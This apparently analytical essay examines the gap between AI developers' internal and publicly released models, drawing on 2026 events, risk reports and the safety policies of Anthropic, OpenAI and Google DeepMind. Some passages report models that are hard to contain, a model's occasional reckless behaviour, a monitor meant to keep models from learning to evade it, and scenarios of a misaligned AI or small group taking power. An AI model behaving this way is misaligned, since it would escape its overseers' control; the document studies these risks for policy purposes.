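Companies also advertise unreleased models, and in 2026 they did this mainly through mathematics. In August, Anthropic announced progress by a research version of Claude on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude raised the proven minimum share of a certain function's zeros that obey the conjecture from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

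The clearest reaction by a rival came in September, when OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it took on the problem after hearing that rival researchers were close to a solution. Those researchers, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had been using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI's effort reportedly used 10,000 AI agents and cost $15 million.

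If that account is right, news of unpublished work was enough to make a competitor commit substantial resources, without any release or announcement. But the account is second-hand, and critics accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had entered into its tools. OpenAI strongly denies this. The episode also concerns a race for a mathematical result, so it doesn't show that OpenAI trained a stronger model any sooner.

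On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had developed with Claude. He published it as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. People still have to confirm that the code states the right problem and contains no hidden assumptions. The next day, two organisations that work on Lean and its mathematical library said they were confident that the proof was correct, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*.

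MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that this endorsement covers the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more general version. The proof has roughly 17 million lines of code and no accompanying paper. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its $1 million prize.

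There is also some doubt about which model was used. Mills attributes the proof to an unreleased research version of Claude, but International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement didn't name a version. If Mills is right, the proof gave rivals better evidence about Anthropic's internal models than the March leak had, because they can check a proof, whereas the leaked drafts were Anthropic's own promotional text. But they can't tell from it how much of the work was Alpöge's or how much computing it took.

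It is too early to know how rivals will respond to the proof. It might itself have been a response to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim, since Alpöge worked on it with Claude for about six weeks and so started in October, after that claim. But Anthropic had already set Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis by August. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all announced advances in mathematics. Companies whose models reach a similar level at a similar time will produce similar results even if they ignore one another.

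A developer could obey a strict limit on releases and still intensify the race by announcing results from models it hasn't released. To prevent this, a restraint condition would have to cover announcements as well, which would hold science back somewhat if the withheld results were valuable.

### Revenue, investment and secrecy

Revenue gives the argument for R a firmer basis, because customers can switch only to a model they can use. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a firm's profit is:

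exp(α × own deployed capability − β × rival's deployed capability)

With α = 2 and β = 1, values the paper uses in its examples, a rival's advance of 0.1 lowers a firm's profit by about 10%. If the firm makes the same advance, its profit rises to about 11% above the original level. The rival's launch costs the firm money until it catches up, even if it knows exactly what the rival is hiding. An unreleased model doesn't directly affect the firm's sales in this way, although it can help its developer build later products.

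Revenue from a launch also helps pay for the next model, but investors can replace some of that money. They invest based on expected profits, which a credible claim about an internal model can increase. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024 without a product. Withholding releases therefore cuts a company's revenue more reliably than its access to capital.

Public offerings give companies another reason to show what their models can do. The Decoder predicted in March that Anthropic and OpenAI would time their strongest releases around their planned share offerings. Alpöge's announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading in November. ETV Bharat says he suggested that he had waited for the launch, while Business Today reports that he said he would have finished earlier if he could. Neither account shows that the company planned the timing, and Anthropic took no part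 in the announcement.

Secrecy is also dangerous because rivals may assume the worst. Uncertainty about Germany's progress helped drive the American atomic bomb project, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped releasing frontier models, as some of their staff have discussed, competitors would lose their best way to estimate how strong that company's models were. Some might relax because they no longer saw new products, but others who had read that internal models are far more powerful than public ones might overestimate how far behind they were.

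An outside evaluator could correct such mistakes without revealing how a company trains its models. To check a company's promise of restraint, a rival needs a trustworthy score for the strength of the company's best model and the date when that score last rose. But a rival that learns it is only slightly behind could cut corners to take the lead.

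## The gap between internal and public models as a risk of its own

Some risks depend mainly on the gap between the strongest existing model and the strongest released one. Suppose that in one world the best public model scores 100 and a company privately has one that scores 130, while in another world the public can use the 130 model too. Anyone who judges risk only by the strongest existing model sees no difference between these worlds. The first is safer if risk is judged by the strongest released model, because hostile users have less to work with. But someone worried about the gap may prefer the second, where no small group has abilities that everyone else lacks and people can find out for themselves what AI can do.

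### Power for the people with access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. People who tried this in the past needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. AI that can do the same work would weaken this check. Leaders might replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally, or someone might build a secret loyalty into systems that other institutions later use. A few people might also have exclusive access to abilities in hacking, weapons design or strategy that nobody else could match.

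Exclusive access is the only one of these dangers that depends directly on the gap. A hidden loyalty could spread further if the developer released the model, although more outsiders would then have a chance to find it. A head of government could staff an army with AI sold to the public. Closing the gap would leave both problems largely in place.

E − R is an imperfect measure even of the risk from exclusive access. If three companies each have an unreleased model of similar strength, each company limits what the others can do with theirs, however far behind the public models are. The leader's margin over its closest rival may therefore matter as much as its margin over the best public model. The near-simultaneous launches of November 2026 suggest that no company then had a long lead, though launch dates are weak evidence of what each was holding back.

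Access to the same model also doesn't make people equally powerful. General release narrows the difference in what each copy can do, but the company selling the model has far more chips than its customers, so it can run many more copies. Its staff may also be able to use a version without refusals.

The argument is mostly about future models. Nobody has documented an attempt to take power with an unreleased model, and at 2026 levels of ability, a lead of a month or two would probably not be enough to take power. The risk becomes more serious if a few months of exclusive use come to mean a much larger difference in ability.

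### A public that sees only weaker systems

In *Beware delaying public deployment*, Lifland argues for a small gap based partly on concerns about power and partly on what people outside the companies can know. He illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario he wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In it, a system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor, Agent-5, which doesn't share human goals. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. Only the leading company and a few senior officials have seen this happen, while the public uses models that are months behind. Lifland thinks this contributes to the lack of an effective response.

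Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a related argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at essentially all intellectual work. He argues that if a company developed AGI in secret, a small group would have to judge whether it was safe, without criticism from the many outside researchers who might see a mistake.

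Lifland adds that public models could help society get through the transition to advanced AI. People could use them to work out what is true, coordinate, and automate safety research, and outside safety researchers would have better models to study. He also thinks small, frequent releases prepare people better than one large jump after a long delay.

Wide use can reveal dangerous abilities that testers miss, as Pilz and colleagues warned. A developer's own tests are therefore a poor substitute for experience with wide use when a society wants to know what dangers to expect.

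People may not need to use a model to take it seriously. Mills counts the Hugging Face attack and the reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis as public displays of what unreleased models can do. Neither required general release. Disclosure can therefore provide some of the benefits Lifland expects from release, if companies disclose failures as well as achievements. But having the information doesn't guarantee an effective response. *AI 2027* is a story, so although it illustrates how secrecy could contribute to a disaster, it isn't evidence that openness would prevent one.

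### How many months the gap has lasted

The length of internal use has varied a lot, and companies document it unevenly. The table gives the best-known cases.

| Model | Period before general release | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months, ending in March 2023 | OpenAI's technical report |
| GPT-5 | At least three weeks, ending in August 2025 | The time METR had for testing before launch |
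| OpenAI's mathematics model of 2025 | Still unreleased in late August 2025, with months to go | A contemporary account |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Six weeks before its announcement, and no general release under its own name | Dates from Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | In use by mid-July 2026, with no release planned | Anthropic's August risk report |

Delaney and colleagues thought in April 2026 that the period before release had become shorter since GPT-4, though their figure for GPT-5 is only a minimum. But in August 2025, AI Frontiers reported that OpenAI had a model capable of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and would not release it for months. GPT-5's short testing period therefore shows how quickly OpenAI could release one model, but it doesn't measure how far the public was behind OpenAI's best work in every subject.

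How long the public waited for a model as strong as Mythos Preview depends on what counts as catching up. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the public got Fable 5, which uses the same weights as the stronger Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's customers therefore waited 15 weeks for a model at least as strong in ordinary subjects. If OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as capable when it became available through the API on 23 April, the wait was only about eight weeks. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's customers were still waiting after 9 June because of Fable 5's filters. Lifland counts four months without a release because he measures the time until the public can use Mythos itself.

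### Model 2 and the size of the gap in capability

Months don't show how much stronger an internal model is. If models improve by v points a month on some index and a developer releases each one d months after training it, the gap settles at:

E − R = v × d

At 1.25 points a month, the pace used earlier, a three-month wait before release leaves a gap of 3.75 points. If the pace doubles, the same wait leaves a gap of 7.5 points. A company could therefore keep its release schedule unchanged while its public models fell further behind its internal ones.

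Model 2 is the best-documented case of a model that a company intends to keep internal. In June, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained. Its 14 August risk report, which covers the period up to 15 July, describes Model 2 as somewhat stronger, so Anthropic seems to have surpassed Mythos 5 within about five weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic uses both models heavily for coding, work by agents and data generation, and finds Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks. Anthropic's best public model at the time was still Fable 5, as the company confirmed in late July when it launched the less capable Opus 5.

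Anthropic also writes that the step to Model 2 is smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Model 2 leads Mythos 5 by only about a month of progress on Anthropic's general capability index, so an ordinary successor could have closed the gap by the time Fable 5.1 came out in September. Model 2's lead looks larger on the test of how well a model can replace Anthropic's researchers. But Mythos Preview, which is older and generally weaker than Mythos 5, scored higher on that test (54.8% against 50.3%, according to Mowshowitz), so some of that lead may not reflect progress.

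Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and evaluates without intending to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes that the same risk report also covers a weaker one, Model 1. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 might be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors. If it is a specialised research model, the public may be little worse off in most subjects, but if Anthropic withheld it because it would help competitors, it is an example of the incentive that Delaney and colleagues expect to widen the gap as AI takes over more research.

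Measuring the gap is also becoming harder. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements in its models. When two models reach the top of a test, the test can't show how far apart they are, so outsiders may see a small gap even if a large one exists.

### What anonymous sources report

The claim of a much larger gap comes from the unnamed people who spoke to Mills for her 24 November report. They also describe the unreleased models as hard, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. There were more than two dozen of these sources, so it is unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the story. But they gave no scores, and people alarmed about a model may be more willing to talk to a reporter than colleagues who aren't. According to the report, the internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

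The companies' on-the-record statements are narrower. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the pace of releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson confirmed that it had delayed a pretraining run. Neither statement gives the size of the gap. OpenAI's published perplexity figures put its next internal model ahead of GPT-6.2, which supports the claim that a gap exists, but they don't show whether users would find the improvement modest or very large.

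The main concern in the report's sources is a different gap, between what models can do and how well people can control them. If that concern is right, it is a reason not to release the models, but a company that stops releasing models and keeps developing them will widen the gap between internal and public models. At 1.25 points a month, a year without releases from any developer would add 15 points to that gap, roughly as much as the public frontier would normally gain in that year.

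Some insiders have proposed a compromise. Business Today's *Stop training new models*, which summarises the Axios report, says that businesses, science and mathematics would get access through products, while the full capabilities would be kept from the public. That could narrow the gap in what the economy gets from AI. But people could not explore the models freely, so they would still find it hard to learn what else the models can do, and the companies would decide which uses to allow.

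### The case for giving defenders a head start

There is a strong case for keeping some gap. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance at a leading developer and its spread to many other users. Society can use this time to prepare. AI Frontiers applies the term only to the period of internal use, when cybersecurity firms could use a new model to find and repair flaws before attackers get anything comparable. Toner's buffer also includes the months that open-weight models take to catch up, but a developer that delays release lengthens only the period of internal use.

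Anthropic put this idea into practice with Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. A general release would have given attackers and defenders the same tool for finding software flaws at the same time. Defenders have to find and repair many flaws, while an attacker needs only one, so a head start gives defenders time to make repairs before attackers have the tool.

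The developer can also use the time to build safeguards. Anthropic planned to use what it learned from Mythos Preview to prepare the release of later models. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights a gap in the company's classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons that lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. This supports caution about releases that rely on filters. But a six-week delay might easily have been too short to find a fault that went unnoticed for eleven months.

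A head start is most useful while defenders still urgently need to use the model to repair flaws and get the repairs to users. A published repair can itself show attackers where to look, as Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox illustrated. Once most users have installed the repairs, further delay brings less benefit, while the public remains uninformed. How long a delay remains useful also depends on the subject. Lifland thinks defence is probably harder against biological attacks than against cyberattacks, but that refusals can limit biological misuse while hindering defenders less than they would in cybersecurity. That is a reason for lasting filters on biology and a limited head start in cybersecurity.

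Anthropic was similarly specific, attributing its decision to withhold Mythos Preview largely to the model's cyber capabilities. It believed, though with considerable uncertainty, that the risk of catastrophe from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons would have stayed low even with general release. Yet the decision kept the public from using the model for anything. Fable 5 later showed that a developer can withhold one kind of capability and release most of the rest. If filters like Fable 5's prove reliable, defenders can keep a head start in a dangerous subject while the public sees nearly the model's full strength in others. That would address much of Lifland's concern about understanding, but less of the concern about power, because hacking is one of the abilities a small group could use to take control.

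### Lifland's concessions

Lifland accepts that delay reduces misuse in the near term, and describes a strategy that might be best against misuse for some years, which is to delay every release long enough that it never advances the public frontier. The gap would then stay large, and defenders would always have much better AI than attackers. This strategy is close to the rule against releasing anything stronger than the best public model.

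He objects that the strategy would cost a lot of revenue and would work only if companies stuck to it. If a company gave in after a long delay, or a competitor released a much stronger model, the public would face several steps of progress at once, with no time to adapt to each. He also suspects that the worst misuse may eventually involve technologies invented by future superintelligent systems. In that case, he thinks, how well a society handles advanced AI in general will matter more than particular defences against today's biological or cyber threats.

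Lifland's other main concession is that release helps competitors with their own research, which shrinks the leader's margin and leaves it less room to slow down at a critical point if it wanted to. He suggests blocking requests for help with frontier AI development, as Anthropic has begun to do with Fable. This would reduce the help competitors get, but it would also leave the gap between internal and public models open in AI research, where it worries him most.

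He guesses that general release looks good given most people's beliefs and values, unless they care mainly about human misuse over the next weeks or months. He calls the post less polished than he would like and says he could easily change his mind. The answer depends mainly on how soon misuse could become catastrophic compared with takeover by an AI or a small group. Someone who expects an engineered pandemic before any such takeover has good reason to accept a wider gap for a while.

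### How rules change the gap

The formula for the gap shows why it matters which act a rule restrains. Suppose that models improve by 1.25 points a month and a developer normally releases each one after three months. The table shows the eventual size of the gap under different rules, assuming progress is otherwise steady.

| Rule | Points gained per month | Months before release | Gap in points |
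|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 1.25 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Release three months later | 1.25 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Train at half the pace | 0.625 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Both | 0.625 | 6 | 3.75 |

Delaying release doubles the gap, while slowing training halves it. Doing both leaves the gap unchanged, but the public gets each new capability later. This is why Lifland recommends against delaying release unless the developer also slows training and internal use. The table probably understates how much a rule on release alone would widen the gap, because more months of exclusive use may speed up the developer's research and so raise the pace in the second row.

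A rule against using a model internally before its release works differently. An unused model can still be ahead of the public ones, so the gap as defined by E and R remains. But the company's staff don't have a stronger assistant than everyone else, and they aren't using the model to build its successor. For the concern about power, this is nearly as good as having no gap, as long as nobody breaks the rule or steals the weights.

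In 2026, companies showed restraint in both release and training. Withholding Mythos Preview from general release while staff used it heavily widened the gap. Restraint in training narrows the gap if releases continue. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused its riskier training by trial and error on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor this training, designed so that models don't learn to evade it. Such a pause delays a model by weeks at most, but it doesn't leave staff with a stronger tool in the meantime.

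Governments can widen the gap too. Lifland's examples are US export controls on Claude Fable, a restriction on the release of GPT-5.6, and laws that impose duties before a public launch. He thinks the controls on Fable may have also delayed its internal use, though not its development. He also worries that legal liability for harm might lead a company to delay products that could injure customers while it continues to use the same models itself.

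Delaying releases might still be worthwhile as a first step. Lifland thinks it very possible that a company or government that gets used to delaying releases will later find it easier to delay internal use or training. He hopes people who favour a delay for this reason will acknowledge the reason, at least to themselves. Otherwise they may succeed in stopping releases, regard the problem as solved, and leave fewer people with access to the strongest models.

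A narrow gap between internal and public models can also be unsafe, because a developer can close the gap by releasing a dangerous model on the day training ends. A cap on the gap would therefore need to be combined with other limits.

### Access for outside researchers and officials

A developer could seek the benefits of release without its dangers by giving access to selected outsiders. This might limit the power of the company's leaders if the outsiders are independent, have several different employers, and can use the model well enough to notice and resist misuse. Davidson and colleagues favour sharing the most dangerous capabilities among several parties for this reason. Defenders in Glasswing also gain some protection. But partners whom the company chooses, and whose contracts allow only cybersecurity work, are in a weak position to check the company.

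Lifland accepts that giving safety researchers, policymakers or businesses access would have some benefits for public understanding, but he guesses that it would miss most of the benefits of general release. Officials may learn what a model can do while voters and most experts do not. In *AI 2027*, a few senior officials are among the people who know, but their knowledge doesn't help.

Mythos Preview shows the benefits of selected access. Anthropic had outside groups, including government organisations, test the model for dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control before announcing it. It also published a full system card, its first for a model it did not make generally available, so anyone could read about the model's capabilities and occasional reckless behaviour six weeks after internal use began. This was much better than secrecy, but readers had to trust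 Anthropic's choice of tests and examples.

AI Frontiers recommends that the US government require companies to disclose more about their best internal models and have CAISI test models earlier in development, since policymakers otherwise can't track what is emerging. Most outside reviews come late, and earlier testing would address that. It would help officials most if they could also act on the findings before the company used the model widely.

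METR had no complaint about how Anthropic's February risk report presented the available evidence. But in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR writes that it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion of very low risk based only on the evidence in the original report. It was reassured partly by evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6. Some of that evidence may not have come from public use, but a reviewer who must judge a model before release doesn't have evidence from the months that follow. When METR published its reviews on 8 May, Anthropic's staff had already been using the much stronger Mythos Preview for more than ten weeks.

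## What company pledges, safety policies and laws count as the frontier

Most company rules and laws for frontier AI don't distinguish the strongest existing model from the strongest released one, though their wording usually fits one better than the other. People still argue about what Anthropic promised and which frontier it meant.

### Anthropic's early pledge

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and did not release it. In *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), the company explained that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead. It said it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between Claude and the "public state of the art" was smaller.

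Anthropic held back a release, and the word "public" makes the strongest released model the reference point. The essay doesn't specify whether Claude was ahead of the public models. In a comment under the forum copy, *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, one reader took the sentence to mean that Claude was still slightly ahead, but wasn't sure. That reading fits the delay, since a model weaker than the public ones could not have advanced the public frontier. The question soon lost its practical importance because OpenAI launched GPT-4, which was stronger, on 14 March, the same day Anthropic opened Claude to more customers.

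The essay explains a past decision and makes no promise about later models. In it, Anthropic also wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities research, because it didn't want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. But it argued that safety research needs frontier models, and that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious developers studying systems far behind the frontier.

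The evidence that Anthropic made a stronger promise is second-hand. People who talked to the company's leaders in 2022 have since described a policy of training models at or near the frontier for safety research while releasing only second-best ones. Critics usually quote the wording that Anthropic would not "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", which also became public through people who said they had heard it from the company. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others this impression, and later released models that the company itself described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. But at least one person with long ties to the AI safety community had never heard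 of such a policy before Claude 3 launched in March 2024.

Anthropic's leaders probably said something like this in private. But the recollections don't establish their exact words, and whether Claude 3 broke the promise depends on those words.

Anthropic launched the strongest version, Claude 3 Opus, with a table showing that Opus beat GPT-4 on every test where both had scores. The margin was 0.4 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and almost 15 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Someone defending the launch could cite MMLU to argue that Opus had not *meaningfully* advanced the frontier, while a critic could cite GPQA to argue that it had. In a footnote, Anthropic said that the table covered models on sale, that its comparison with announced but unreleased models was in a separate document, and that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version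 of GPT-4.

Opus probably advanced the frontier, at least in some subjects, if "the frontier" meant the best public model. If it meant the best model anywhere, nobody outside the leading companies could tell whether Opus had advanced it, because OpenAI or Google might have had a stronger model in training. A promise about the strongest existing model is therefore much easier to keep, or to appear to keep, than one about the strongest released model. The recollections fit a promise about released models better, since a policy of releasing only second-best models makes sense to outsiders only if they can see which model is best.

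Anthropic no longer presents itself this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a safety-minded company can pull its rivals towards better practices more strongly when it leads, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has tried to navigate this tension for six years. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic commented, "you can't do safety from second place." A company that believes this can't promise to release only second-best models, although it could still limit how far ahead it gets.

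### A 14-day wait before internal use

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic pledged to wait 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier" before using it internally for research on future models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. Staff may apparently use the model for other work during those two weeks.

The phrase raises the same question as the old pledge. If the frontier is the strongest model in existence, Anthropic would have to know how strong its competitors' secret models are to tell when the rule applied. If it is the strongest released model, the rule would cover nearly every new flagship. The rule would be easiest to apply if "frontier" meant Anthropic's own previous best model, which is how Anthropic used the word when it wrote that Mythos 5 advanced "our capability frontier". On that reading,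 a model like Model 2 would trigger the wait regardless of what OpenAI or Google had.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and paused the general release of new ones. He attributed the pretraining delay to the company's own security and safety standards, not to a comparison with anyone else's model.

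### Rivals' models in Anthropic's safety policy

In *Core views*, Anthropic also said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. The Responsible Scaling Policy followed in September 2023. Its first version compared the danger of misuse with non-AI baselines such as search engines and textbooks, so a dangerous model needed stronger safeguards even if a competitor already sold an equally capable one.

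A footnote in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to consider weaker safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. The introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, therefore slightly oversimplifies when it describes the older approach as reducing the risk from the company's own models to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

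In February 2026, Anthropic changed its safety policy to give much more weight to what competitors do. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. Calvin's list of complaints describes this as abandoning the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop.

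An appendix to the policy contains the competitor clauses that remain. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it doesn't have one, it must delay until it does, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
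- **All relevant competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then at least match their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.

If a single competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

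These clauses count models that competitors have developed or will soon develop, whether or not they are released. The frontier is therefore the strongest model that exists or that competitors are expected to build soon.

Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a significant lead. The policy sets no minimum number of months or points, and the company expects that it will often lack the information to be sure. It has to delay only when it has clear evidence that nobody else is close, which favours going ahead. If rivals keep their models secret, Anthropic will rarely have such evidence. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a few months isn't a significant lead, the duty to delay will rarely apply.

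The clauses also leave out an important case. Suppose three competitors are close to building a highly capable model, and two are careful but one is reckless. Neither clause requires Anthropic to delay, because it is not clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are careful. This is consistent with its argument that stopping alone would do little good in such a situation, but this is also when a delay might seem most urgent. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the clauses don't cover, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

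### When a model becomes "highly capable"

Under the policy, a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as before, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research, with further acceleration likely to follow.

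Progress is twice as fast when one year brings as much as two years would at the old pace. In Anthropic's example, computing and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a baseline year, so effective scale grows 9-fold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. The company compares the current pace with the one it would expect without significant AI help and with the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The reference point is a past rate of progress, so whether Anthropic has met the threshold doesn't depend on the strongest existing model or the strongest released one.

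Small changes to such a baseline can move the threshold a long way, and Anthropic revised it twice in 2026. In its notes on the April revision, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the threshold refers to doubling progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it excluded cases where AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual pace but AI restored it to normal, Anthropic would not have met the threshold, even though half its progress came from AI.

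By then Anthropic was close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

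The system card for Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model, while the filing is about where the research is going.

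This makes the clause about a clear lead hard to apply. The clause depends on having, or being about to have, a highly capable model, but Anthropic met the threshold through a trend and didn't name the future models it had in mind. The clause also requires clear evidence about rivals. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications of its finding, so outsiders can't tell whether it considers itself obliged to delay. METR said Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing material that included forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check the finding either.

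### Baselines that stay fixed

For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares its models with the best of 2023. Its threshold concerns AI that can replace scarce human experts. To judge whether a well-funded team would otherwise have needed such an expert, Anthropic imagines a world "with access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

Fixing the baseline to one year prevents small steps from adding up unnoticed. Suppose a company may not release a model more than 15 points above the baseline, and the best public model improves from 100 to 110, 120 and 130. If the baseline is always the previous public model, each step is 10 points and the company never breaks the rule, but if the baseline stays at 100, the model at 120 breaks it. A moving baseline measures how much danger each release adds to what the public can already use, while a fixed one measures how much danger AI has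 added since the chosen year.

Anthropic doesn't specify whether "the best AI models as of 2023" include unreleased ones. This makes little difference to a judgement made in 2026, because public models have long since overtaken both the released and unreleased models of 2023.

OpenAI chose an earlier date for a similar purpose. The April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, compares the help a model could give a novice in making a known biological or chemical threat with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. For AI research, it compares a model's effect on researchers with their work in 2024. OpenAI's models therefore can't become acceptable just because other companies' models have become equally dangerous, unless OpenAI invokes a separate clause about competitors.

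### Competitors in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies

That clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then loosen its own requirements in the same area. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

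OpenAI's clause covers both development and release, so a rival's internal model can count. But OpenAI would find it much harder to confirm the capability and safeguards of a model it can't use, so in practice the strongest released model is more likely to count as the frontier. The clause lets OpenAI loosen its requirements in response to a reckless competitor, but it doesn't tighten them when OpenAI has a long lead, whereas Anthropic's policy can tighten Anthropic's requirements when Anthropic has one.

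OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, it also requires them during development. Neither level depends on what other companies' models can do, so a model that reaches Critical capability is subject to the stricter rule even if competitors reached that level first.

Google DeepMind also uses absolute capability levels. Its Frontier Safety Framework at first focused on external launches. In the September 2025 version, the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its levels for AI research, so such deployments need their own justification. In the February 2025 version, the company warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because society would benefit only if all of them did.

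### Which models Anthropic has to report on

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover all publicly deployed models. It must cover an internal model only if the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model exceeds earlier ones in this way, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

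A model's ability to help make chemical or biological weapons can trigger these duties if the model is public and significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, but not if the model is internal. This division roughly follows who can cause each kind of harm, though it gives less weight to malicious employees and thieves.

Anthropic compares each model with its own earlier ones, so it can apply these rules without information about competitors. To justify going ahead on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks anyway, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. When this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must approve the report. Anthropic devoted a section of its August 2026 report to how it covers unreleased models.

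### "Most advanced" models in shared definitions

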